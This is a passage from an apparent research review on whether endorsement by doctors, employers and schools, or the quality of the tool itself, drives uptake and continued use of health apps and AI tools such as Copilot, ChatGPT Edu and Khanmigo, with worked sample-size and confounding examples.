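The experiment probably understates how much an endorsement influences a first purchase, because Xie and Or told people how useful each app would seem to them. A real patient who has never opened an app may judge its usefulness by what the doctor says. Their statistical model also assumed that support has the same effect on the odds for weak and good apps, so it can't show whether endorsement helps weak apps more.

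*Eliciting Preferences for the Uptake of Smoking Cessation Apps* reports a similar experiment with 337 adult smokers, who could choose one of two apps or neither. A user rating of 4.8 stars influenced their choices more than any other feature. Such a rating is hard to classify because people may treat it as a sign that others approve of the app or as a measure of its quality.

The smokers in the choice experiment picked one of the apps in 90% of their choices. When Jackson and colleagues actually offered Smoke Free to smokers who wanted to quit, only about a quarter took it up. The two groups of smokers differ, but choosing an app in a survey also takes only a second and involves no commitment. Choice experiments can show which features attract people to an app, but not whether they would still open it a month later.

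### The size of a trial that could separate the two effects

None of these trials uses the full two-by-two design, in which people get a good or a weak tool, with or without a recommendation. The IntelliCare trial had four groups, but it combined recommendations with coaching, and everyone had the same apps. Arean and colleagues varied the app but not the endorsement. Xie and Or varied both, but only for hypothetical apps.

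A real trial of this kind would need more people than most of those above. In the invented figures used earlier, the two groups to compare had 30% (weak tool, endorsed) and 40% (good tool, not endorsed) of people still using the tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 353,

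or 1,412 in all four groups. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 75 people per group, as in the IntelliCare trial, the gap would have to be about 22 points to give the same chance.

The average effect of endorsement is easier to detect because all 1,412 people contribute to the estimate. The trial could reliably detect an average effect of about 7 points for either endorsement or quality. It is much harder to tell whether endorsement helps weak tools more than good ones. In the invented figures, endorsement adds 15 points for the weak tool and 10 for the good one, and detecting that 5-point difference would take about 2,600 people per group, or 10,400 in all.

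*Digital Engagement Strategy and Health Care Worker Mental Health* describes a randomized trial at an American university health system. For six months, the system sent some of its employees text messages with links to its mental health services and short symptom questionnaires. The other participants could use the same services but got no messages. The trial had 1,275 participants, 642 of whom got the messages, according to *Proactively Delivered Digital Mental Health Support for Health Care Workers*. Adding a weaker version of the service, and assigning participants to one version or the other at random, would have made it a four-group trial of both messages and quality.

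The number of participants a trial needs depends on how many people keep using the tool. If 3.3% did so without a recommendation, as in the review of consumer apps, detecting a doubling to 6.6% would require about 674 people per group. Researchers should also measure use from the app's own records for everyone assigned to a group, including people who never installed it, because questionnaires would lose perhaps a fifth of the participants.

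A doctor may find it hard to recommend an app warmly to one patient and stay neutral with the next. The researchers could instead randomly assign doctors, each of whom would present the app the same way to all their patients. But patients of the same doctor tend to behave alike, so each extra patient adds less information. With 20 patients per doctor, and 5% of the variation in use due to differences between doctors, the trial would need to be 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large as one that randomizes individual patients. That comes to about 2,750 patients and 138 doctors, compared with the five doctors in Porter's study.

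## Surveys, experiments and usage logs of AI tools introduced by employers

Unlike a doctor prescribing an app, an employer can forbid rival AI tools, fine workers who ignore the approved one, and count every question they type. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard collected the broadest evidence on milder forms of employer support by surveying Danish workers about AI chatbots and linking the answers to official records of jobs and pay.

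### Encouragement in Danish workplaces

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports on a survey answered in late 2024 by about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. They worked in 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, such as teaching, accounting and software development. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, 83% had used a chatbot for work and 21% used one daily, compared with 47% and 8% of workers whose employers didn't encourage it.

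The relative gap is larger for daily use (2.6 times as many people) than for ever having used a chatbot (1.8 times), although the gap in percentage points is smaller. Among people who had tried a chatbot, 25% (21/83) of those encouraged to use one did so daily, compared with 17% (8/47) of those not encouraged. If encouragement had only persuaded reluctant people to try a chatbot once, that share would have been lower with encouragement.

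The 47% includes workplaces that provided a chatbot or training without encouraging use. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports these initiatives separately, and the last column of the table is calculated from its percentages.

| Employer's initiatives | Had used a chatbot at work | Odds compared with no initiative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1 |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 4.6 |
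| Workplace chatbot only | 57% | 1.9 |
| Training only | 69% | 3.2 |
| All three | 93% | 19 |

Daily use was 7% with no initiative, 18% with encouragement only and 28% with all three initiatives. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that tools and organizational support may strengthen each other, but the figures for first use can be explained without such an effect. If each initiative multiplied the odds of first use independently, all three together would multiply them by about 28 (4.6 × 1.9 × 3.2) and bring first use to 95%, slightly more than the actual 93%.

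Workers in the survey said whether their employer encouraged chatbots, allowed them without encouragement, prohibited them or had no policy. They also said whether the workplace had its own chatbot, and whether they had taken a chatbot course organized by their employer. The training question therefore recorded attendance, and people who sign up for such a course are probably keener than colleagues who don't.

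This comparison also doesn't separate encouragement from permission, because the workers without encouragement include some whose employer prohibited chatbots or had never mentioned them. Some of the 35-point difference between 41% and 76% may come from people who wanted to use a chatbot and only needed to know it was allowed. Comparing only workplaces that allowed chatbots would come closer to measuring the effect of encouragement itself.

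Humlum and Vestergaard compared people in the same occupation and adjusted for age, gender and work experience. The results held when they also adjusted for the firm's age, size and productivity, and for the tasks that people did. They also held when the researchers used coworkers' answers, instead of each person's own, to measure the employer's policy. This check matters because daily chatbot users are more likely to have noticed that their employer approves of chatbots.

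Employers' choices were still not random. Younger, more productive and privately owned firms encouraged chatbots somewhat more often, but the recorded characteristics of firms explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Most of the reasons for encouragement are therefore unknown, and some could affect use directly. For example, a manager may start encouraging chatbots because half the team already uses them, or because the staff are unusually comfortable with new software.

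The comparison has one advantage over most studies of prescribed apps because the quality of the tool probably varied less. ChatGPT was the dominant chatbot in Denmark, and anyone could use it for free. Workers who had encouragement but no workplace chatbot probably used much the same products as workers who had neither, so better software is unlikely to explain why so many more of the encouraged workers had tried a chatbot.

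People whose employers encouraged chatbots also reported more benefits, such as saved time and better work. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that encouragement should draw in people who gain less, which would lower the average benefit. People with clear permission may use chatbots for more valuable tasks, or they may report what their employer hopes to hear. The official records don't show which explanation is right, because two years after ChatGPT's release, users' earnings and hours had not changed measurably compared with non-users', even at workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

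### Telling workers how much time ChatGPT could save

In an earlier survey, reported in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) tested whether better information about the tool would be enough. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they asked workers which of six typical tasks in their occupation ChatGPT could complete in half the time. A randomly chosen group then saw experts' answers for the same tasks, with a short explanation of each. The others saw only a summary of their own answers.

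Seeing the experts' answers moved the workers' estimates about 15% of the way toward the experts'. More than half of this change remained two weeks later, but the workers who had seen the answers were no more likely to have used ChatGPT in the meantime.

A change in belief this small was unlikely to have a visible effect. If a worker's estimate was 30 percentage points below the experts', closing 15% of the gap would raise it by 4.5 points. In the survey, a one-point difference in beliefs went with a difference of about 0.2 points in intended use, so this worker's intended use would rise by about 0.9 points. The experiment shows that one page of expert opinion doesn't change behavior much, but people might respond more to a colleague who demonstrates the tool on their own work.

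Many workers also had reasons not to use ChatGPT that estimates of time savings could not address. Even among those who thought it could halve the time a task took, at least half didn't plan to use it for that task. Of these, 43% said they needed training and 35% said their employer restricted its use. The later finding that encouragement and training go with much higher use is consistent with these answers, but it comes from a survey without random assignment.

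Both groups in the experiment had access to the same ChatGPT and differed only in the information they received about it, so the experiment did not test quality as people experience it. To test that, an employer would have to randomly assign staff a better or worse assistant for several weeks and see who kept using it. A written estimate can only change people's initial opinion, which a few failures outweigh in the Bayesian example.

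### Use of Microsoft 365 Copilot over six months

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, used software logs to follow employees of 66 large firms. When Microsoft released its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, each firm could buy only 300 licenses. The firms agreed to give some of these to employees chosen at random from a pool of 7,137 volunteers or nominees, and to leave the rest of the pool without one for six months. Nobody had to use Copilot for particular tasks.

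More than 90% of the people with a Copilot license tried it. Weekly use peaked at 55% when they first got access and held steady at about 37% in the last two months. Part of the early peak probably came from curiosity and the introductory training that some firms offered. Only 1.6% of license holders used Copilot every week.

Random assignment shows the effect of having a license but not the effect of the employer's backing, because everyone with a license got it from their employer. The differences between firms are more informative. People opened Copilot in 6.3% of weeks on average at the firm with the lowest use, and in 75% at the firm with the highest.

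A person's employer explained 25.6% of the variation in use, their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 11.8%, and their industry explained less than 5%. With 66 firms and about 3,600 license holders, the employer would explain only about 2% by chance. All the firms had bought the same product, so something about the workplace must matter a great deal. Dillon and colleagues suggest training and management, but they didn't measure either.

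Better software settings or work better suited to the tool could also explain part of the difference. People at firms with high use were more likely to use Copilot in Teams, the meeting program, where it may be more valuable if several colleagues use it. If so, an employer's push could make the tool itself more useful, and endorsement and quality would not be separate causes. However, the share of a person's close coworkers with a license explained almost none of the variation in use.

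The participants may not represent typical employees. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, most firms kept their highest-priority employees out of the experiment so that those employees were sure to get a license. This probably lowered the measured use. On the other hand, the firms had all volunteered to be early users. The first version of Copilot was also weaker than current assistants.

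*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) found similar differences between firms in later data. It examined records from more than 1,500 organizations with ChatGPT business subscriptions, which varied widely in how quickly and how broadly their staff used the tool.

Use doesn't always fall after the first weeks. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, customer service staff could choose whether to use an assistant's suggestions in each chat. They used them in 21.5% of chats, and average daily use rose during the experiment. Each new chat gave staff another chance to use the suggestions, whereas an office worker may have to remember that Copilot can summarize an email thread. By contrast, *TVS Sidekick* (2025) reports that prompts to the British firm TVS SCS UK's own assistant fell from more than 500 in the first two months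 of monitoring to about 250 in the next two.

*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) used questionnaires to study 124 people at an American state's transportation department, most of them new to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Respondents revised their expectations of its usefulness, but their trust in it and their intention to use it barely changed. In Bhattacherjee's theory of continued use, a change in perceived usefulness should also change the intention to continue. With only 124 respondents, the study could have missed a modest change.

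### Managers who use the tool themselves

A manager can endorse a tool by using it in front of the team. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied this among tens of thousands of software engineers at Microsoft. From January to April 2026, they recorded who opened Copilot CLI, a program that writes and changes code on an engineer's instructions. They counted as retained anyone who used it on at least five of the first 14 days.

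The table shows how several circumstances changed the odds of trying the program and, among those who tried it, of being retained. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code.

| Circumstance | Odds of trying it | Odds of being retained |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manager had used it in the past two weeks | +82% | +22% |
| More than a quarter of colleagues under the same senior manager had used it | +216% | +66% |
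| Engineer made two or more pull requests a week | +34% | +31% |
| Engineer had used an older Copilot on more than 60 days | +83% | −12% to −15% |

If 50% of engineers whose managers did not use the program kept using it, the 22% increase in odds would mean that 55% of those whose managers did use it would keep using it. The manager's example seems to matter much more for whether engineers first try the program than for whether they continue. How much code an engineer wrote mattered about equally at both stages, perhaps because people who write a lot of code have more occasions to find the program useful.

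Part of the drop from 82% to 22% could be due to who tried the program, since a manager's example, like a doctor's recommendation, may bring in less interested people. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also can't tell whether people copied their manager or whether teams doing the same kind of work took up a tool together because it suited that work.

Experienced users of the older Copilot were more likely to try the new program but less likely to keep using it. They already had an adequate assistant to go back to. A patient with a prescribed app may have no obvious alternative, so the same disappointment might not lead them to stop using it.

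### A quota with fines

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant in March 2025. The assistant could search the company's technical documents and customer records. After a month, only 14.8% of the staff had tried it. The company then ordered everyone to send at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of 200 yuan (about 2% of monthly pay) for repeated failures.

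By the end of April, 46% had tried the assistant, and by the end of June, 59.1% had. About four in ten had still never used it after three months of warnings and possible fines.

Those who did use it often did the minimum. Among people active in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last days of the month. Gong and colleagues used a language model to help read the queries and found that 31% were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

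In July, headquarters halved the quota to 100, but branches adopted the lower quota at different times and some never did. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare branches with the lower quota to branches that still enforced the old one. The lower quota reduced use by about 29 queries per person a month, of which 26 were repeated or off-topic. Useful queries fell by 2.7, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 12 to a rise of about 6.

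So most of the use that depended on the higher quota had little value. Useful queries continued almost unchanged when the quota fell, as one would expect if people sent them because they found them useful. This is only a partial test of what happens when an employer relaxes a requirement, because everyone still had to send 100 queries a month. Nobody knows how many useful queries would have continued without a quota.

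Sales staff in branches with the lower quota sold about 7% more. They may have spent less time inventing queries, or used the assistant for more useful tasks. The estimate comes from only eight branches, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 14%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

This company's logs show that sustained use can be a poor measure of success when an employer counts it. An analyst who saw only the monthly totals would have concluded that the higher quota worked better. But when the quota fell, even people who had tried the assistant voluntarily in March made fewer repeated and off-topic queries, so interested employees had also been padding their totals because of the quota.

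### Tools that employers haven't approved

Many employees use AI tools that their employer has not endorsed. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 58% regularly used AI at work. They mentioned free public tools (70%) more often than tools from their employer (42%), and 44% admitted to using AI against company policy. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which 40% of companies had bought a chatbot subscription, but employees at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work.

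These figures show that people don't need an endorsement to use a chatbot regularly. They are weaker evidence that people prefer unapproved tools, because many employers offered no chatbot and their employees could only use public ones.

Use despite an explicit ban is stronger evidence of perceived quality, because people risk their jobs by doing it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Some whose companies prohibited AI used it secretly because they didn't want to lose the productivity gain, which they considered especially important for people with their disability. Such cases show that some people will use a very useful tool despite their employer's disapproval, but interviews can't show how many others obeyed the ban.

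### When employees can compare two tools

The decisive comparison in the two-by-two design is between an endorsed weak tool and an unendorsed good one. The closest cases involve employees who have an approved tool but would rather use another, since people can often try both at work.

In an internal memo in November 2025, Amazon urged its engineers to use Kiro, its own coding assistant, and said it would not support additional outside tools, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* reports that engineers needed formal approval to use outside tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code for live products.

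About 1,500 employees backed a call for Amazon to adopt Claude Code, even though Amazon said roughly 70% of its engineers had used Kiro, its in-house tool, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code, but the Company Keeps Pushing Its Own*. Kiro runs on Anthropic's Claude models, so the engineers' complaint must have been about the software around the model or the restriction on Claude Code. Amazon later gave its staff access to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.

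The company's backing evidently got most engineers to try Kiro but didn't end the demand for a rival. The strength of that demand is harder to judge, because the 1,500 people chose to take part in an online discussion and nobody has published how many engineers switched once they could.

In early 2026 Microsoft approved both Claude Code and Copilot CLI, which is made by its subsidiary GitHub, although only some divisions and individuals got Claude Code. Developers preferred Claude Code, according to The Decoder, which cites a report by The Verge. Microsoft then decided to withdraw most Claude Code licenses by the end of June. An executive explained that Microsoft could adapt Copilot CLI to its own needs, and unnamed sources also mentioned cost. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) describes the same decision at a time when firms were pressing staff to use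 as much AI as possible.

It isn't clear that the engineers preferred the better tool. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared weeks when an engineer used one of the tools with weeks when the same engineer used neither. Engineers completed 24.9% more pull requests in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks with Claude Code. But different people used the two tools, perhaps for different tasks, and a minor correction counts the same as a major feature when pull requests are the measure. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot CLI.

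Use of Copilot CLI at Microsoft will probably rise after the withdrawal, but that won't show that engineers prefer it, because they will have lost the alternative. For this reason, Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their study before the change.

The American Bazaar reports a survey of technology workers that gives a rough idea of how much a company's backing affects which AI tools its employees use. At Microsoft, 34.8% favored Claude and 32.2% Copilot, while only 14.2% of all respondents relied on GitHub Copilot. Working at Microsoft may therefore have more than doubled Copilot's share without putting it ahead of Claude, though the two figures may refer to different Copilot products. At Meta, 50.7% favored Claude and only 8.2% used the company's own Meta AI, so a company's backing can also have very little effect.

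The same thing happens with office assistants. Futurism cites a survey in which the share of Copilot subscribers who named it as their main chatbot fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026, though some of these subscribers may have paid for Copilot themselves. TechRadar's *Microsoft is struggling to sell Copilot to corporations* describes companies that bought Copilot and found that staff wanted ChatGPT, which many already used at home. Staff may have preferred ChatGPT because it was familiar rather than because it worked better. Familiarity would also help an approved tool if the employer introduced it before staff had used a competitor.

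### Which health findings carry over

Encouraging people to start using a tool seems to increase first use more than continued use, in workplaces and clinics alike. The example set by managers at Microsoft and the personal help with setting up the pain app in Lausanne both fit this pattern.

Self-selection is a problem here too, because employees choose whether to use a tool and employers choose which tools to encourage. When employees ask their company for Claude Code, as when patients ask their doctor for an app, the endorsement may follow from a preference they already had.

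The evidence on guidance applies less well to chatbot training, because a therapist who writes every week helps a patient through a fixed program, while a chatbot course teaches skills that people can use for years. The effect of a course might therefore last longer than the effect of a coach's phone calls. No study here randomly assigned people to chatbot training and followed them for months.

An employer can block a website or cancel a license, but a doctor who prescribes one app can't stop a patient from downloading another. If an employer withdraws permission to use a good tool, the approved one can therefore look more popular than it is. Price probably matters less for workplace tools than for prescribed apps, because many employees already use free chatbots.

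Use at home could show whether people keep using a tool when their employer has no say. PYMNTS's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* reports that the share of people who went from using Copilot at work to also using it privately ranged from under 50% among Mac users to 79% among the oldest workers. But many people have Copilot on their own computers because Microsoft includes it with its software, so private use isn't fully a free choice either.

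Workplace programs differ most from ordinary prescriptions in pay and monitoring. German doctors rarely see how often a patient opens an app, whereas the Chinese company counted every query and could fine people for sending too few. Under supportive accountability, a coach should check only things that people control. Employees do control how many queries they send, but that also made the count easy to inflate. Some health programs could have the same problem, since patients who get gift cards for completing modules of an addiction app can click through the modules without learning anything.

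## Studies of AI tools introduced by schools and clinicians

A school can reserve part of the week for a tool and have an adult supervise while students use it. A doctor who prescribes an app cannot schedule or supervise a patient's use of it at home. A university may simply give everyone a chatbot account and let students decide whether to use it.

### University licenses and students' own accounts

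In early 2025 California State University (CSU) bought access to ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for universities, for all of its roughly 470,000 students and 63,000 employees. The first contract cost $17 million for 18 months. In May 2026 CSU renewed it for three years at $13 million a year, according to Local News Matters (2026).

People at CSU had activated more than 140,000 accounts by September 2025, according to The Orion, a student newspaper. That is about 26% of those eligible. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) puts the share at about 47% a year later. Both figures measure only uptake, so a student who logged in once counts the same as one who uses the account every day.

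Many more students used ChatGPT without the university's help than with it. California State University's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026) reports that 84% of the about 81,000 students who answered a fall 2025 survey used ChatGPT, but only about one in four got AI tools through the university. At least 59% of respondents, or 70% of the ChatGPT users (59/84), must therefore have used it only outside the university's license. Only about one in six students answered the survey, so the true shares may differ.

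The license may not have created many new users either. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of Middlebury College in Vermont, cites a survey in which 85% of American college students used AI for coursework in 2025. CSU's 84% for ChatGPT is similar, although the survey questions differ.

Some CSU students avoided the university's ChatGPT Edu and preferred free ChatGPT because they feared someone could monitor their activity on the university version, according to the Cal State Student Association's *CSU Students' Response to the CSU AI Initiative* (2026). Many others didn't know they had access to ChatGPT Edu. The report draws on discussions among student leaders and doesn't measure how common either reason is.

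The students also had reason to be careful about using AI. Among the professors who answered CSU's survey, 18% forbade AI and 22% discouraged it, while 19% encouraged it and 6% required it. A professor may therefore threaten to punish a student for using a chatbot that the university endorses. CSU's non-teaching staff don't face that conflict, and 68% of them got AI tools through the university.

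Critics of such contracts worry that students will take a license as a recommendation. The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the University of California agreed in November 2026 to pay $1.2 million a year for ChatGPT access, and that faculty warned this could signal endorsement of AI in all courses. At CSU, 61% of the students surveyed disagreed that their professors encouraged them to use AI in coursework, so most seem to distinguish the university's position from their professors'.

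No study in this section logged students' use of both an approved chatbot and chatbots they chose themselves. *Evaluating AI-Powered Learning Assistants in Engineering Higher Education* (2025) examined a course's own AI tool. In total, 46 students sent its chatbot 555 messages, or about 12 each, but the logs couldn't show whether they were also using ChatGPT. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) covers 11,406 enrollments in 200 classes at 10 institutions, but the researchers picked the institutions and classes where the most students had adopted the AI tutor. Its records can therefore show how students use a tutor in classes where many have adopted it, but not how many would use one in an ordinary class.

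### Lesson time and supervision

Several school trials have both usage logs and a recommended amount of weekly use. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials with 355 elementary students, who had an AI reading tutor and at least two 30-minute sessions a week to use it. Some also had a human tutor who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading.

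The other trials used Khan Academy, a free website with math videos and exercises. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports on a trial of on-site support staff in Indian boarding schools. *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively* (Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) reports on an earlier trial of weekly coaching for teachers in Arlington, Texas. Neither trial involved generative AI. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) examines the use of Khan Academy together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in Tennessee.

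| Program | Support | Minutes a week | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reading tutor, after school | Scheduled sessions | 2.2 | 30 |
| | Sessions and human tutor | 3.2 | 30 |
| AI reading tutor, in school | Scheduled sessions | 5.2 | 30 |
| | Sessions and human tutor | 9.7 | 30 |
| Khan Academy, India | Training and encouragement | 7.2 | about 28 |
| | The same plus on-site staff | 47.4 | about 28 |
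| Khan Academy, Texas | Coached teachers, grades 7–8 | 7.8 | 60 |
| | Coached teachers, grades 3–6 | 34.7 | 60 |
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo, Tennessee | Compulsory remedial sessions | 30.2 | about 30 |

These averages limit how many students can have reached the recommended 30 minutes a week. If 10% of students had averaged at least 30 minutes, the whole group would have averaged at least 3. Without a human tutor, students averaged 2.2 minutes in the after-school reading program and 5.2 in the other, so at most about 7% and 17% of them reached the recommended level. With a human tutor, the limits rise to 11% and 32%. The real shares were probably much lower, because students who used the software for less than 30 minutes also contributed to the averages.

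In Tennessee, students averaged the recommended 30 minutes, but the median was well below that, so probably fewer than half of them met the recommendation. The figures include students who had already left the remedial program because their math had improved. Those still in the program averaged 38 minutes.

Scheduled time alone was not enough to get students to use the reading tutor regularly. Without human help, only 61% of students in the after-school program and 53% in the other program logged on at least once. On average, students used the software in only four or five weeks of programs that ran for 14 to 31 weeks. Those who used it tended to be the stronger students, so the extra practice went disproportionately to children who needed it less.

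The human tutors increased use by about 1.0 minute a week after school (95% interval −0.1 to 2.1) and 4.4 minutes in school (0.7 to 8.1), even though their conversations with students took up almost half of each session. The tutors had no clear effect on reading scores or on whether students ever logged on. Mohr and colleagues' theory predicts that regular contact with a person will increase use. Use did increase, but it started so low that the students still fell far short of 30 minutes.

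The support staff in India had a much larger effect. All 83 schools had access to Khan Academy, initial training and encouragement to use it, so the endorsement was about the same whether or not they had support staff. In the 28 schools that had them, the staff also scheduled two compulsory sessions a week, supervised them and dealt with power cuts and bad internet connections. They rewarded steady practice with certificates and earphones, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening Implementation of Computer-assisted Learning (CAL) to Improve Student Math Outcomes*. In an earlier year without such staff, only 44% of 27,309 registered students ever logged on.

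The trial can't show which of the staff's tasks mattered most. Compulsory sessions may explain the 22 extra minutes of weekly practice during school hours, but practice outside those hours also rose, by 15 minutes, perhaps because of the rewards or because someone was checking.

Whether the Indian students practiced enough depends on the target. J-PAL gives a target of 120 minutes a month for the original program, the figure in the table, but 120 minutes a week for the schools in the trial. Students with support staff exceeded the monthly target by about 70% but reached only 40% of the weekly one.

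### What teachers did

Class time probably explains part of the difference between age groups in Texas. Grades 3 to 6 had 70 minutes of math a day, and their teachers, who kept the same students all day, could also fit in practice at other times. Grades 7 and 8 had 50 minutes. Teachers of both age groups had volunteered and got the same coaching. However, nobody assigned class time at random, and older students may also be less willing to practice.

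Students practiced much more with some teachers than with others. Among students with coached teachers, the classroom explained 24.6% of the variation in practice, close to the 25.6% of the variation in Copilot use that Dillon and colleagues traced to the employer. In both cases, people had the same product and some formal backing for it, but how much they used it depended heavily on where they worked or studied.

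Oreopoulos and colleagues interviewed 12 teachers whose classes practiced a lot and five whose classes practiced little. The first group set fixed times for practice, treated the target as an obligation and followed up with students who fell behind. The second group saw the program as something to try if time allowed, and one teacher in it admitted that it was hard to make students practice because the teacher didn't want to do it either. A school district's endorsement may have little effect on students if their teacher doesn't share it.

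There is less evidence for grading. Some of the successful teachers graded practice, especially for older students, but others used candy, stickers or a leaderboard, so grades don't seem necessary. None of these trials tested whether grades help. Supervised lesson time has the strongest support, because assigning it together with other on-site help greatly increased use in India.

Increasing practice at home is harder for schools. *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning*, by Oreopoulos, Dong and Low, describes a Toronto trial in which teachers already assigned Khan Academy practice. To support that practice, researchers offered some parents of struggling students about an hour a week of extra online tutoring at home for their children. The paper reports that participation was the main obstacle.

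### Compulsory practice and optional conversation

The Tennessee trial shows how students use an optional AI tutor in an otherwise compulsory program. In each of 18 middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly selected one or two grades whose struggling students would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial math sessions. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which often included other math software. Khanmigo, the AI tutor, offers hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers.

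Students had to practice in these sessions but could ignore the AI tutor, and most usually did. In the second year, 96% of the 563 students with activated accounts sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student wrote to it on only about one practice day in three, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

Few of the messages resembled a conversation with a tutor. About 39% were short answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 13% were minimal replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. Another 9% had nothing to do with math. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

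The school endorsed both the exercises and the tutor, and both were free and on the same screen. Students did about the recommended amount of the compulsory exercises but made little use of the optional tutor. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of obligation from that of quality. Obligation is the obvious explanation for the difference, but students may also have found the exercises more useful than the tutor.

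In January 2026 Khan Academy made its tutor, Khanmigo, easier to reach by having it open automatically shortly after the page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages. Students still in the program had about 2.6 chats a week in both fall and spring, although their practice time rose from 42 to 48 minutes.

Students in the selected grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in math over a school year, roughly the gain expected from the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without AI, based on earlier research. The trial compared the whole program with ordinary remedial lessons, so it can't rule out a small benefit from Khanmigo.

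### AI tools in therapy

There is much less research on generative AI introduced by clinicians. In *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that supported group therapy in NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression. They link the tool to better outcomes and engagement, but the study was observational, and at least one author is affiliated with Limbic, the company behind the tool.

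Patients who took up the tool chose to do so, and that alone could make it look effective. Suppose half of the patients are well organized and attend 80% of their therapy sessions, while the other half attend 50%. If 70% of the organized patients and 30% of the others take up a tool that does nothing, attendance will be:

Users: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71%

Non-users: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 = 59%

The useless tool appears to raise attendance by 12 percentage points. Causation could also run the other way, because a patient who quits therapy after the first session has little time to start using the tool. A fairer study would randomly offer the tool to some therapy groups and compare everyone in those groups with everyone in the rest, whether or not they used it. In the Smoke Free trial, this kind of comparison showed no benefit from offering the app, even though the people who took it up quit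 smoking more often.

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to a generative AI tool or digital workbooks. Participants worked on their own for six weeks. Those with the AI tool engaged more with the exercises and materials, but their clinical outcomes were no better.

This trial is useful evidence on quality because both groups got their materials through it and only the tool differed. A more engaging tool increased use without any doctor's recommendation. The AI tool was apparently more appealing than the workbooks but no more effective, which shows that appeal and effectiveness are separate parts of quality. Within the AI group, people who engaged more with the personalized features had a larger fall in anxiety. The features may have helped, or people who were already improving may have had more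 energy to use them.

Neither study shows what a clinician's recommendation adds, because the group-therapy patients already had a therapist and the trial participants used the AI tool without one. No study here compares patients whose clinician introduced an AI therapy tool with people who found the same tool themselves. Results from older guided programs suggest that a referral adds little when a therapist is in regular contact, but it is unknown whether this holds for a chatbot that can reply at any hour.

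### Chatbots without an intended dose

Most of the health programs had a fixed number of lessons, so researchers could at least count how many each patient finished. ChatGPT Edu has no set number of lessons, and the right amount of use depends on the student's courses and on what each professor allows, so researchers can't measure adherence to it.

Whether students used Khanmigo as intended depends on the measure. Khan Academy recommends an amount of practice, but not a number of conversations with the tutor. If one try is enough, 96% of the students in Oreopoulos and Low's logs used the tutor as intended. If students should consult it whenever they make a mistake, the median student did so 17% of the time. A student who can correct a mistake alone may not need the tutor, so the second measure would count some good decisions as failures.

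Use of the AI tool in the engineering course rose around deadlines and exams, so a count of active users 30 days after the start could be high or low depending on the exam calendar.

A general-purpose chatbot may also change a great deal after an institution endorses it. CSU's contract runs for three years, so it will cover models that OpenAI hasn't released yet. If use falls in the second year, the endorsement may have lost its influence, or an update may have made the chatbot worse. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need a record of which version people used and when. Oreopoulos and Low could test the change to Khanmigo only because they knew its date and had individual messages from before and after it.

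Heavy use may not be desirable, and its value could depend on the course. Among the Tennessee students, those who mastered more skills improved more, but the number of chats was not linked to improvement once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. Aaron DeRosa, an English professor at a CSU campus, told Torres that ChatGPT can help with assignments that test ideas but can prevent learning in those that test whether students can write sentences.

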